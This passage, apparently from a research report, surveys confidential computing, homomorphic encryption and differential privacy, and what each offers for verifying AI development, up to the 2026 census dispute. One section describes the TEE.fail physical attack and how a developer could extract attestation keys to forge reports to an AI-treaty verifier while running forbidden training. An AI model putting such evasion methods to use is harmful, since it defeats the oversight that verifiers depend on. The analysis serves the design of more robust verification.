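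Customers can use a GPU's confidential mode without checking its attestation. According to the 2025 release notes, the driver in full confidential mode holds back all work until a "GPU-Ready" setting is switched on. NVIDIA's attestation software can switch it on after a successful check, but the user can also do so by hand. NVIDIA recommends regular attestation. A customer who skips it gets the encryption without knowing whether the machine is genuine.

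Cloud services have taken time to offer confidential GPUs. Google's Confidential Space lets several organisations pool data without showing it to each other. According to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), Google announced general availability of H100s there in June 2026, more than two years after NVIDIA's general release of the feature. That month Google also previewed confidential machines with one model of Blackwell GPU, in every region that had the ordinary version.

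### Apple, Meta and Google

The largest known uses of confidential computing for AI belong to companies that make phones or phone apps. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the AI models on its devices. At first it ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it was extending the service to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors running TDX and Google's Titan security chip.

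Apple devices automatically check each server's attestation and send requests only to servers running software that Apple has approved with a cryptographic signature. Apple promises to publish every program that runs on the servers, to provide research tools, and to give researchers in its bug bounty programme access to live servers in a research mode. An outside auditor has examined Apple's controls over the system that sets up the servers (Apple).

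According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher at the security company used this access to find a flaw in Private Cloud Compute, and Apple paid $150,000 for the finding. As with Signal's contact discovery, the flaw was in the service's own code, where attestation could not detect it. Publishing the software makes such flaws easier to find.

Outsiders can inspect the software, but they must trust Apple about much of the rest, such as who can enter the buildings. Apple also said the Google version would gain its full protections gradually over a summer preview.

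Meta announced a similar service for WhatsApp, called Private Processing, in April 2025. It uses AMD's confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs for features such as summaries of unread messages. The WhatsApp app compares the server's attestation with a ledger of approved software that a third party keeps, so Meta should not be able to swap in different software without leaving a record. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. Its main outside check at launch was a review by NCC Group, a security consultancy. Such a review covers only the version the consultants saw, whereas Apple's arrangement lets researchers do their own checks on an ongoing basis.

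In all three cases, the company that runs the servers also writes the phone software that checks them. It can make that software rely on attestation through an update that reaches users within weeks, without having to persuade anyone else to look at an attestation report. These companies go to this effort because they want users to trust them with private data. A regulator checking an AI developer does not control both the servers and the software that checks them, and the developer may gain nothing from passing the check except permission to continue.

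### The IDC survey

Private companies outside this small group are harder to observe. The most detailed figures come from *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025), which reports a July 2025 survey by the market research firm IDC for an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium. IDC questioned 600 people at manager level or above, in seven countries and 15 industries, at organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees. All of them worked every week on specifying or developing systems that process confidential or regulated data.

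Of these organisations, 18.3% ran confidential computing in production and 56.7% were piloting or testing it. Another 18.7% planned to deploy it within 24 months, and 6.3% had no plans. Production use was 37% in financial services, 29% in healthcare, 21% in government and 8% in all other industries.

IDC also asked what challenges or risks the respondents saw in adopting it:

| Challenge | Share of respondents |
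|---|---|
| Validating attestation chains of trust | 84.5% |
| Niche technology with limited proof that it works | 77.7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 74.7% |
| Differences between cloud providers that lock customers in | 68.2% |
| Lack of standards | 62.2% |
| Loss of computing performance | 21.3% |
| Writing code for a specific design | 19.7% |
| Managing encryption keys | 16.3% |
| Checking the evaluation of third-party components | 13.8% |
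| Setting and enforcing rules for enclaves | 13.7% |

The five most common answers concern trust, skills and standards, and most of these problems would remain even if the technology ran at full speed. Performance and programming, which held back the first version of SGX, rank much lower. The top answer, the difficulty of validating attestations, matters especially for AI verification. A bank that encrypts its data in the cloud has some protection against a curious cloud employee even before it learns to validate attestations, but a treaty inspector needs to validate them from the start because they are the evidence.

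Regulation seemed to help. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to protect data "at rest, in use or in transit", and confidential computing protects data in use. 77% of respondents said DORA made them more likely to consider confidential computing, with 52.1% saying "a little more likely" and 24.9% saying "much more likely".

The survey warrants caution because its sponsor exists to promote the technology. Linux Foundation's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* (2025), the press release from the consortium's parent body, counts pilots as well as production users in reporting that 75% of organisations "are adopting" it. Pilots often don't lead to production use, and fewer than a quarter of that 75% had reached production. The sponsor had less reason to exaggerate the obstacles, so the survey's findings on those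 are more believable than its adoption figures.

IDC also drew its sample from people who already handle sensitive data, half of them in finance, healthcare and government, where production use is most common. The 18.3% is therefore likely to be too high for companies in general. Respondents also appear to have overstated their use. Only 73% called themselves familiar or very familiar with confidential computing, yet 75% said their organisations were using or testing it, so some must have reported a project in a technology they did not call themselves familiar with.

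The DORA result is weak for other reasons. Only 165 of the 600 respondents were in EU countries (France and Germany), and many of those did not work in finance. When IDC asked about priorities, only 22% of all respondents, and 44% of those in financial services, gave DORA compliance top priority. Respondents could also say that the law made them slightly more likely to consider a purchase without committing to buy anything.

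The report's figures also disagree with each other. IDC asked which other privacy technologies the organisations used or were considering, and the main chart gives lower numbers than the appendix:

| Technology | Chart | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Secure multiparty computation | 40.5% | 49% |
| Federated learning | 39.8% | 48% |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 33.0% | 40% |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | 26.8% | 33% |

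Each of the chart's figures is 17% to 19% smaller than the one in the appendix, which suggests that IDC calculated them from different groups of respondents, although it labels both as the full 600. The share of respondents whose top security priority was protecting workloads from outside attackers also differs, at 56% in the text and 68% in the appendix. The adoption figures match in both places, but these errors make it unwise to rely on differences of a few percentage points. The safest reading is that, four years after AMD brought SEV-SNP to market, somewhat less than a fifth of the organisations most likely to want confidential computing had it in production.

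### Physical attacks in 2025

Three months after the survey, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an estimate of around $170,000 for such a set-up in earlier research. The researchers extracted secret keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, taken from fully updated machines that the checking service rated as trustworthy.

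A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, describes how the TEE.fail attack used extracted attestation keys to forge a TDX statement. Its software fingerprints were nonsense, but it still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The attackers also ran AI workloads on NVIDIA GPUs without any protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. The GPU depends on the processor beside it for part of its protection, so compromising the processor was enough to defeat both. Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier against servers with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail extended the problem to the current type.

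Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to resist such attacks. AMD planned no firmware update. According to the forum post, an update cannot repair the memory encryption in Intel's existing processors, so a real fix would need new chips.

The companies' position is defensible for an ordinary cloud customer, because only an employee or an intruder could open a server, and the cloud company has strong reasons to stop both. Bues advises customers to make sure their providers are reputable and keep their buildings physically secure.

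### When the owner is the party being checked

That defence fails when the party being inspected owns the building. Suppose a developer has agreed to train only models below a certain size, and its chips must report their software to a foreign verifier. The developer's engineers can open a server whenever they like, practise on spare machines and take as long as they need. Once they have obtained a signing key, they can run a forbidden training job on unprotected hardware and send the verifier a signed statement that names the approved software.

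The equipment costs under $1,000, which is no obstacle to a company that spends billions on chips, let alone to a state. Attestation from a machine that a rival controls is therefore about as reliable as the physical safeguards around the machine. Those might be inspectors, cameras and seals, or a tamper-proof enclosure if engineers can build a good one.

Some changes in 2026 make a stolen key less useful. Apple keeps a ledger of every piece of hardware in its server fleet at Google, and it cannot remove an entry without leaving evidence. A key from a machine bought elsewhere should therefore fail, because that machine is not in the ledger. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation that rests on at least two independent manufacturers, so breaking one company's chip is not enough. An AI agreement could copy both measures if the parties could agree on a list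 of machines and inspect them at installation. Neither measure would help much against an owner who could extract keys from each manufacturer's part in a listed machine.

In June 2026, Google made Intel's attestation service available as an alternative verifier for Confidential Space. This separates the check from the cloud company, as Lugani and Narjala say, but Intel still vouches for its own processors. A service that relied on the same keys as Intel would have accepted a forged attestation that passed Intel's checks in 2025. NVIDIA claimed in its Rubin announcement that hardware attestation ensures the system is "tamper-proof", but attestation alone cannot stop someone from opening the case.

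The strongest pressure for better physical protection may come from AI companies. NVIDIA now promotes a design (NVIDIA) that lets the makers of leading AI models install them on customers' machines while keeping the weights secret. Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights in this way. As in AI verification, the machine's owner is not trusted, and the weights may be worth far more than the equipment needed to steal them. Commercial customers of SGX never pressed Intel to defend against the owner of a server. If model makers start to lose weights from their customers' data centres, chip companies will have buyers willing to pay for that defence, and an AI verification scheme could use the same hardware.

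## Homomorphic encryption: fifteen years from proof to phones

An intruder who opens a server running homomorphic encryption finds only encrypted data, so the physical attacks that defeated SGX and TDX would not expose it. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested the idea in 1978, but nobody had a secure general method until the cryptographer Craig Gentry published one in 2009. For much of the fifteen years before Apple put homomorphic encryption on its phones in 2024, it was too slow for almost any use.

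### Adding two numbers without seeing them

Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* explains the method with a scheme that needs only whole numbers. His version encrypts single bits, but the same approach works for the digits 0 to 9. Suppose Alice wants a server to add 2 and 3 for her.

1. Alice picks a secret key, say 1,009.
2. To encrypt 2, she takes a small random number that ends in 2, say 12, and adds a random multiple of her key: 12 + 57 × 1,009 = 57,525.
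3. To encrypt 3, she does the same with a small number that ends in 3: 23 + 84 × 1,009 = 84,779.
4. The server adds the two encrypted numbers and returns 142,304.
5. Alice divides 142,304 by 1,009 and gets a remainder of 35. The last digit is 5, which is the sum of 2 and 3.

Cryptographers call the small random numbers, 12 and 23, noise. Without them, both encrypted numbers would be exact multiples of 1,009, and the server could find the key with Euclid's method for finding greatest common divisors. With noise and a key thousands of digits long, there is no known efficient way to find the key.

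### Why multiplication is the problem

The noise that protects the key also limits how much the server can calculate. When the server added the two numbers, their noise grew only from 12 and 23 to 35. If it multiplies them instead, it gets 4,876,911,975, which leaves a remainder of 276 when Alice divides by her key. That is 12 × 23, and its last digit, 6, is the correct answer. If the server then multiplies the result by 57,525 again, the noise becomes 3,312, which is larger than the key, so Alice gets a remainder of 285 and reads off a 5. The correct answer is 2, the last digit of 2 × 3 × 2.

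A longer key leaves more room for noise, but any fixed key allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row. Additions and multiplications of bits can express any program, and long programs need long chains of multiplications.

Alice could clear the noise by decrypting the intermediate result and encrypting it again, but then she would be doing much of the work herself. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, lets the server clear the noise instead. Decryption is a calculation, so the server can carry it out on encrypted data. Alice gives the server a copy of her secret key, encrypted under a second key. The server encrypts the noisy result again under the second key, then uses the encrypted copy of the secret key to remove the inner layer of encryption without seeing the data. The old noise disappears with that layer. The decryption adds some new noise, but as long as this is less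 than the noise it removed, the server can repeat the process and compute indefinitely.

Bootstrapping works only if the scheme can run its own decryption and still have room for one more operation. The whole-number scheme could not quite do this, because dividing by a very long key takes too many multiplications. Gentry solved the problem by publishing a disguised hint about the key, which allows part of the division to be done in advance. The scheme's security then also depends on nobody being able to decode the hint.

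Gentry also pointed out that under any scheme the server has to process every item of data, because if it skipped half of them it would learn that they did not matter. A user who reveals which 1% of the data holds the answer can cut the server's work by a factor of 100. Apple later made a similar trade.

### How slow it was, and is

*Implementing Gentry's Fully-Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* (Gentry and Halevi, 2011) timed the first complete version of the scheme, which had public keys as large as 2.3 gigabytes. Ducas and Micciancio later compared a new method with HElib, the leading software at the time. In 2016 lecture notes, Barak estimated how much computation it would take to run AES, a standard cipher, on encrypted data.

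Most of the recent measurements come from Google, where Jeremy Kun leads work on HEIR, a compiler that converts ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data. Kun (2024) compared single operations, and Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, timed whole AI models. A 2026 poster, *HEIR Fully Homomorphic Machine Learning with a Universal Compiler*, gives a bootstrapping time on Google's AI chips.

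| Year | Task | Encrypted | Ordinary | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | One bootstrapping | 30 seconds to 30 minutes | – | – | Gentry and Halevi |
| 2014 | One bootstrapping, HElib | 6 minutes | – | – | Ducas and Micciancio |
| 2015 | One bit operation with bootstrapping | 0.5 seconds | – | – | Ducas and Micciancio |
| 2016 | Running the AES cipher | – | – | About 1,000,000 | Barak |
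| 2024 | One logical operation | 1 millisecond | 1 nanosecond | About 1,000,000 | Kun |
| 2026 | Small fraud-detection model, one processor thread | 2 seconds | 0.5 milliseconds | 4,000 | Kun |
| 2026 | Recommendation model, one processor thread | 5 minutes | 10 milliseconds | 30,000 | Kun |
| 2026 | The same model on one GPU | 0.5 seconds | 10 milliseconds, without a GPU | 50 | Kun |
| 2026 | One bootstrapping, Google AI chip | 20 milliseconds | – | – | HEIR poster |

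The tasks differ too much to form a single curve. For example, HElib refreshes many values in one bootstrapping, whereas the 2015 method refreshes one bit. The figure of 50 understates the slowdown because a GPU would speed up the ordinary model too. The figure of 4,000 is also too low, because the fraud model is so small that it needs no bootstrapping and its input fits in a single encrypted block, and because Kun left out the time for sending data and setting up keys. For processors in general, *The Future of Fully Homomorphic Encryption System* (2025) cites a slowdown of more than 100,000.

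In 2021, Gentry estimated that speed had improved eightfold each year (Asecuritysite, *Four Generations of Homomorphic Encryption And An Eight-fold Improvement Each Year*, 2021). The table suggests a slower pace of two- to threefold a year, with bootstrapping falling from between 30 seconds and 30 minutes in 2011 to a millisecond per operation in 2024. That is still a gain of at least 30,000 times in 13 years, but it was not enough for large AI models. Kun reports that encrypted language models take seconds to produce each token, roughly a word, even with eight GPUs. After each token, the user's device has to decrypt the result and prepare it for the next step.

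### Special chips

In 2021 Intel and Microsoft joined DPRIVE, a programme run by the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, to build a chip for homomorphic encryption. Intel said it would measure progress on training and running AI models with encrypted data. It demonstrated a chip called Heracles at a conference in February 2026. In Intel's tests, the chip ran 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Xeon server processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*.

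Those figures cover seven basic operations, not whole programs. If a program that ran 100,000 times slower than normal gained as much, it would still be about 20 to 90 times slower. Most programs would gain less, because arithmetic isn't the only bottleneck. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rosemary* that leading systems spend 71% to 85% of their running time moving data between storage and the processor. Even at the lower figure, a chip that did the arithmetic instantly would make the program only 1.4 times faster. The team proposes doing part of the calculation inside the storage device and reports a 3.7-fold gain over earlier accelerators.

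Memory is another limit. Each user of an encrypted service has to supply keys for the server to compute with, and Google's largest demonstrations need about 40 gibibytes of them per user. One user's keys would take up most of the 48 gigabytes of memory on a Heracles card, and a service with a million such users would have to store about 43 petabytes of keys.

Start-ups are building chips too. Google works with Belfort, Niobium, Cornami and Optalysys, which computes with light. In August, Kun (2026) wrote in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* that Google planned to show the speed of its partners' accelerators "in the near future". He expects GPUs and Google's own AI chips to bring the technique into production before specialised chips reach data centres in quantity. Niobium (2026) already runs a cloud service for encrypted computing and released sample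 programs for it in October. One searches a database for records that resemble an encrypted query, much as Apple's phones do.

### What runs on phones

Apple described how it uses homomorphic encryption in October 2024. An iPhone can look up who is calling, fetch a company's logo for an email, or check whether a parent has blocked a website, all without revealing the number, the company or the address to the server. The phone encrypts its query, the server does the same arithmetic on every entry in its database, and the phone decrypts the reply.

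Photo search is harder because the phone needs the closest match, not an exact one. When a photo seems to show a landmark, the phone turns that part of the picture into a list of numbers that describes it. The server has similar lists for known landmarks and must find the closest. *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale* (Rishi and Mughees, March 2025) explains why encryption alone was not enough. Apple needed to handle tens of thousands of queries a second with less than a megabyte of data for each. Tiptoe, a research system that encrypts everything, handled 909 queries a second at 17.4 megabytes each on a database of 3.2 million entries, assuming 10,000 processor cores. Storing the database on the phone was also impractical, since 50 million entries would take up 12 gigabytes.

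Apple's engineers gave up a little secrecy for speed by sorting the landmarks into groups and having the phone send the server the group to search. To hide what this reveals, phones also send fake queries at random times, and an outside company's relay strips out the user's network address. The remaining leak stays within a differential-privacy budget of 0.8. On the same test, the system handled more than 25,000 queries a second at 0.56 megabytes each, enough for about two queries a day from each of a billion devices.

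Rishi and Mughees say the features run on over a billion devices, a figure that measures availability rather than use. The photo search also relies less on the 2009 breakthrough than the dates suggest. According to Kun, Apple's applications can use tricks to avoid bootstrapping, which is the slowest part and needs most of the extra keys. The references in *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption* date the encryption scheme, BFV, to 2012.

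Microsoft's Edge browser had begun using homomorphic encryption earlier, in 2021, to check saved passwords against lists of leaked ones. Kun has heard rumours of a manufacturer that diagnoses customers' factory machines using encrypted data, but knows of no public proof.

All the confirmed uses are lookups with a short query and a short answer. In each, one company writes the software on the user's device and sets the rules for the server. Caller lookup is a partial exception because app developers can run their own servers, but Apple still wrote the phone software and fixed the encryption settings. None of these companies had to persuade customers to learn cryptography.

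In every case, too, only the user needs the answer. Kun says people who want to use the technique often stumble on this, because they find that the server needs to learn something. A server that checks an encrypted fingerprint, for example, can't see whether it matched. It could ask the user's device to decrypt and report the result, but the device could lie unless it supplied a separate mathematical proof. An inspector who relied on an AI developer to decrypt a test result would have the same problem.

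### Standards in 2026

Apple could choose its own encryption settings, but companies that want their systems to work together, or to satisfy a regulator, usually need a published standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published one in 2019, *IT Security techniques — Encryption algorithms — Part 6*, but it covers only ElGamal and Paillier, two older schemes that each support a single kind of operation on encrypted data.

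ISO's four-part standard for fully homomorphic encryption was still in draft in mid-2026. Member countries had finished voting on the draft of *Information security — Fully homomorphic encryption — Part 2*, which covers exact arithmetic, including the scheme Apple uses. The part on approximate arithmetic, which suits machine learning, had started in December 2023 and was further along, at the final draft stage (ISO, *Information security*, 2026). *Information Security — Fully homomorphic encryption — Part 4*, on schemes that compute with look-up tables, had gone to a second draft by February 2026.

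These standards will help people choose safe settings, but they won't let them verify what the server computed. ISO's *Information security — Fully homomorphic encryption — Part 1* excludes checking that the server calculated the right function. A server could run a different program on the encrypted data, and the user would decrypt a wrong answer without knowing it.

### How much of the delay was technical

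In the early years, nearly all of the delay was technical. When bootstrapping took half an hour, no customer could have paid to make it useful, because only further research could speed it up. *Some applications of mathematics in cryptography*, by the mathematician Steven Galbraith (2021), proposes a half-joking law that new cryptography starts out at least ten times slower than what came before and is fast enough to be practical after ten years.

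Slow computation is a weaker explanation for the later delay in simple lookups. Edge's password check came three years before Apple's features, which run a 2012 scheme on ordinary servers. Photo search still faced a technical obstacle in 2023, when Tiptoe fell short of Apple's target by a factor of more than ten. Apple closed that gap mostly by redesigning the search, and faster cryptography helped little. Another company with the same engineers and wish for privacy could have started sooner, so part of the delay came from a shortage of such engineers and of interest in privacy.

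The shortage of engineers persists. Google said in its August announcement that converting a program efficiently by hand takes a team of cryptographers. Conversion is hard partly because the server can't see the data and so can't use it to decide what to do next. At an "if", an encrypted program generally has to work through both branches, where an ordinary program would follow only one. *SoK: Understanding Virtual Machines over Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Bian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 125 works and concluded that encrypted computing needs its own design methods. HEIR automates much of the conversion, but Kun says users still need expertise to balance speed against accuracy. Niobium publishes instructions that guide AI coding agents through the design, which may reduce the need for specialists.

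For large AI models, the barrier to homomorphic encryption is still technical, and companies that wanted privacy for these models chose protected hardware instead. Apple is the clearest case. In the same year, it used homomorphic encryption for photo lookups but sent larger AI requests to Private Cloud Compute. Confidential GPUs usually slow a model modestly, whereas homomorphic encryption slows even small models by a factor of 50 or more.

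Falling overhead therefore brought adoption only for small computations. Elsewhere customers kept choosing enclaves despite the published attacks on them, and in IDC's 2025 survey 67.3% of organisations would not consider fully homomorphic encryption. The Stack, a technology news site, attributes business buyers' reluctance to latency. Kun looks for uses where both the user's data and the company's model are highly sensitive, since the company could run a less sensitive model on the user's device. He also looks for services with few simultaneous users, because of the keys. Analysis shared between two businesses fits well, and a calculation that takes a week is acceptable if they need only one report a month.

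## Differential privacy: a cheap technique that needed a sponsor

Slow computers never held back differential privacy the way they held back homomorphic encryption for years, because a laptop can add random noise to a table in a fraction of a second. The US Census Bureau was using the technique in a public product two years after computer scientists defined it. Eighteen years after that, in June 2026, the Secretary of Commerce banned it from the Bureau's publications. The arguments in between were about how much noise to add and who had the authority to choose.

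### What the 2006 definition promises

In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, imagined a trusted server that holds sensitive records and answers questions about them with some noise added. Their definition compares two databases that are identical except for one person's record. A publishing method is differentially private if every possible result is almost equally likely with either database:

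Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

M is the publishing method, D and D′ are the two databases, and S is any set of results the method could produce. The privacy budget is ε (epsilon). When ε is close to zero, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so a reader of the result learns almost nothing about the one person.

Epsilon also limits how much an attacker can learn about one person. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour has a certain illness, seeing a result published with ε = 0.1 can make them at most 52.5% sure that the neighbour's record shows it. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 2 it is 88%. The limit holds even for an attacker who already knows everyone else's record.

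The simplest way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism. Say a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have the illness, and the true number is 40. One patient can change the count by at most 1, and this maximum change is called the sensitivity. The clinic draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp, symmetrical peak centred on zero, and adds it to the count. The distribution's scale, which sets the width of the peak, is the sensitivity divided by epsilon, or 1/ε here.

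| Epsilon | Noise scale | Average error | Published figure, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 patient | 37 to 43 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 patients | 10 to 70 |

To check the promise at ε = 1, suppose the clinic publishes 41. The noise was +1 if the true count is 40, or +2 if one patient's record is different and the true count is 39. The Laplace distribution makes +1 e<sup>1</sup> (about 2.72) times as likely as +2, which is the largest ratio the definition allows.

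The error doesn't grow with the count, so an error of 10 that ruins a figure of 40 makes no difference to a figure of 40,000. Privacy budgets do add up, however. Two tables from the same records, each at ε = 1, use a total of 2, and anyone who could ask the same question a hundred times could average most of the noise away. An agency that publishes billions of figures from one survey therefore has to divide one budget among all of them.

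### Who used it, and with what epsilon

The first deployment was the Census Bureau's commuting maps, OnTheMap, in 2008, with an epsilon of about 9. Google followed in 2014 with RAPPOR, which collected statistics from its Chrome browser, such as which home pages unwanted software had set. RAPPOR adds noise on the user's own computer, so the user does not have to trust Google with the true answer.

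Noise added by each user reduces accuracy far more than noise added by a trusted server. A browser that gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question three times out of four, and the false one otherwise, has an epsilon of about 1.1. If the true answer is yes for 40 of 10,000 users, the estimate from these reports will typically be off by about 87, while a trusted server with a similar epsilon would be off by about 1. Only a company with millions of users can learn much this way. RAPPOR, which used a more elaborate version of this method, had an epsilon of about 0.5 for a single report of a user's home page, and about 2 for any number of reports of the same page.

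Apple announced in 2016 that it would use differential privacy to learn, for example, which emoji people type. It did not publish its settings at first. In 2017 a team of academics reverse-engineered the code in macOS and found an epsilon of 1 or 2 for each item of data, but up to 16 a day across all items, with the budget reset daily. Apple objected that the team had added up budgets for different kinds of data, which Apple said it never linked.

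Differential privacy came to AI training later. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, which it had trained from scratch with an epsilon of 2. The training software adds noise to every update of the model, so that no single passage in the training data has much influence. Google said the model performed about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Private training also takes a lot of computation, because it works best with very large batches of text.

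| Year | Use | Epsilon | Most it could multiply an attacker's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | OnTheMap | About 9 | Several thousand |
| 2014 | RAPPOR, Chrome home pages | 0.5 per report, 2 in all | 1.7 per report, 8 in all |
| 2016 | Apple, macOS | 1 or 2 per item, up to 16 a day | 9 million a day |
| 2021 | 2020 census, redistricting data | 19.61 | 330 million |
| 2025 | VaultGemma | 2 per passage | 7 |

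The guarantees for OnTheMap, the census and VaultGemma also allow a tiny probability that the limit fails.

A company can truthfully say it uses differential privacy while setting epsilon so high that the guarantee rules out almost nothing. At an epsilon of 16, the guarantee would allow an attacker to go from a 50% guess to near certainty. The noise may still defeat a real attacker who has less information than this worst case assumes, but the company is then relying on ordinary statistical judgement, as it would have with older methods, and the proof adds little. Remote attestation would not reveal the problem, because approved software can run with any epsilon its publisher sets.

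Even epsilon can mislead. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2025, presents a guarantee as a pyramid with epsilon and the unit of privacy (what counts as one record) at the top. The layers underneath include whether the programmers implemented the noise correctly and who can see the raw data, and a good epsilon means little if one of those fails. The unit matters too. VaultGemma's is a passage of 1,024 tokens, so someone whose address appears in hundreds of passages has much weaker protection than its epsilon of 2 suggests.

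### The 2020 census

The Census Act makes it a crime to publish data from which a particular person's answers can be identified, so the Census Bureau could not simply publish exact figures. According to its *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census*, the Bureau has added noise to census data since 1990, and until 2010 it mainly swapped some households' records between areas.

Publishing only totals does not protect individual answers, because people can work them out from enough totals. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) describes a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing one company's staff numbers would break the law, so the Bureau publishes sums of two. Suppose the sums are 17 for the companies in North Bend, 29 for those in South Bend, 32 for the two breweries, 14 for the two bottlers and 21 for the two publicly owned companies, North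 Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler. North Bend's bottler is counted in both the 17 and the 14, so subtracting one from the other shows that North Bend's brewery has three more employees than South Bend's bottler. Together they have 21, so they have 12 and 9, which leaves 5 at North Bend's bottler and 20 at South Bend's brewery.

The Bureau tried the same thing on its 2010 census. Its staff used a sample of the published tables to reconstruct a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the 308.7 million people counted. Of these records, 46% exactly matched a real one, and 71% matched if the age could be off by a year. The staff then linked the records to commercial databases that contain names, and correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

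The historical demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the test had no control group. They simulated guesses and concluded that chance alone would produce most of the matches, because a large block is likely to contain someone of any given age and sex. This is a fair criticism of the 46%, but it matters less for people who differ from most of their neighbours, who also have the most to lose from being identified. Guessing the most common answer in a block would be wrong for its only Asian family, for example.

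John Abowd, then the Census Bureau's chief scientist, led the change to differential privacy. According to the NPR report *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Michigan Public, 2026), the Bureau's reasons were faster computers and easier access to voter lists and commercial data. The Bureau added no noise to the state totals, so the change did not affect how many seats each state received in Congress.

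Early trial data alarmed rural counties, tribal governments and the officials who draw voting districts, who all feared that they could not use the figures. Noise can change a block's count from one person to minus two, so the Bureau corrected the results to make every count a whole number of zero or more and to make the tables add up. Raising negative counts to zero while forcing the totals to match tended to move people on paper from larger places to smaller ones. The corrections also took large cloud servers to run, which the Bureau could afford.

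The Bureau responded by loosening the guarantee. It raised epsilon from 4.5 in one set of trial data to 12.2 in another in April 2021, and in June it settled on 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. It chose these values to meet an accuracy target. In areas of about 500 people or more, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within five percentage points of the true figure at least 95% of the time. Neither the theory nor any law sets the value of epsilon, so complaints from data users strongly influenced the choice.

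Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the method. In June a panel of three federal judges declined to block it, and the state later dropped the case. The Bureau kept the method, and states drew their voting districts from the noisy data, but the privacy budget was more than four times the smaller of the Bureau's trial settings.

### The dispute over 2030

At first the Bureau planned to do the same again. According to the Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* (2025), a working group compared ten methods, including suppression, rounding and three kinds of swapping. It scored them against seven principles, such as whether the Bureau could measure the remaining risk, and concluded that noise with a formal guarantee was the best way to protect block population totals. The Bureau's policy committee adopted this recommendation and chose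 to keep state totals exact.

The pressure against this plan was political. America First Legal, a law group that White House aide Stephen Miller helped found, sued in 2025 to force the Bureau to issue new 2020 results, as Michigan Public reports. Judges ruled that it had sued too late, and the group refiled, this time against a different technique. Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) quotes an official at the White House's Office of Management and Budget who wrote in April 2026 that the census had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction".

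Some opponents also wanted to be able to learn individuals' citizenship status. Dwork quotes a complaint, in a paper from the Center for Renewing America, that differential privacy would make this impossible even if the census asked about citizenship. The budget office's director founded the Center, and the office is now reviewing a proposal to ask about citizenship in the 2030 census, according to Hardy's *Counted* (2026).

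On 4 June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce signed the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). The order requires the Census Bureau to protect privacy by coarsening, which means rounding or grouping figures. The Bureau may withhold figures as a last resort, but it may not add noise to any statistical product. The ban covers differential privacy, the swapping that the Bureau had used since 1990 and, as the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms, synthetic data.

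The department argues that noise made the statistics less accurate and damaged public confidence in them. Its spokesperson did not respond when NPR asked for examples of the "indiscriminate use" of noise that the department had complained of. Accuracy is a legitimate priority, and experts without a political stake had also criticised the 2020 figures. But coarsening loses information too. If the clinic in the earlier example rounded its count to the nearest ten, the average error would be about 2.5 patients, against 1 for Laplace noise at ε = 1. The Bureau's working group had considered rounding and suppression only a year earlier and preferred noise. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026), which takes no side, says that the debate depends on the difference between a policy choice and a statistical judgement. The working group's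 preference for noise suggests that the ban was a policy choice.

After the order, the Bureau's managers told a statistics conference on 2 August that they were not discontinuing any products, but conceded that some data would become impossible to publish (Hart (2026), *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*). Two days later they indefinitely postponed the annual results of the American Community Survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use the data, blamed the order. The results came out on 29 October, the survey's first release under the new policy.

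The Bureau plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for comments. Abowd told NPR that the Bureau would have to redesign the redistricting data completely, and that he was "pretty sure" most mapmakers would find coarsened data unusable. A new president could revoke the order, but not before January 2029. The Bureau had intended to finish its design by the end of a dress rehearsal in 2028, and its peak production starts in 2029, so a reversal would probably come too late to help.

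### Whether lost accuracy is a technical limit

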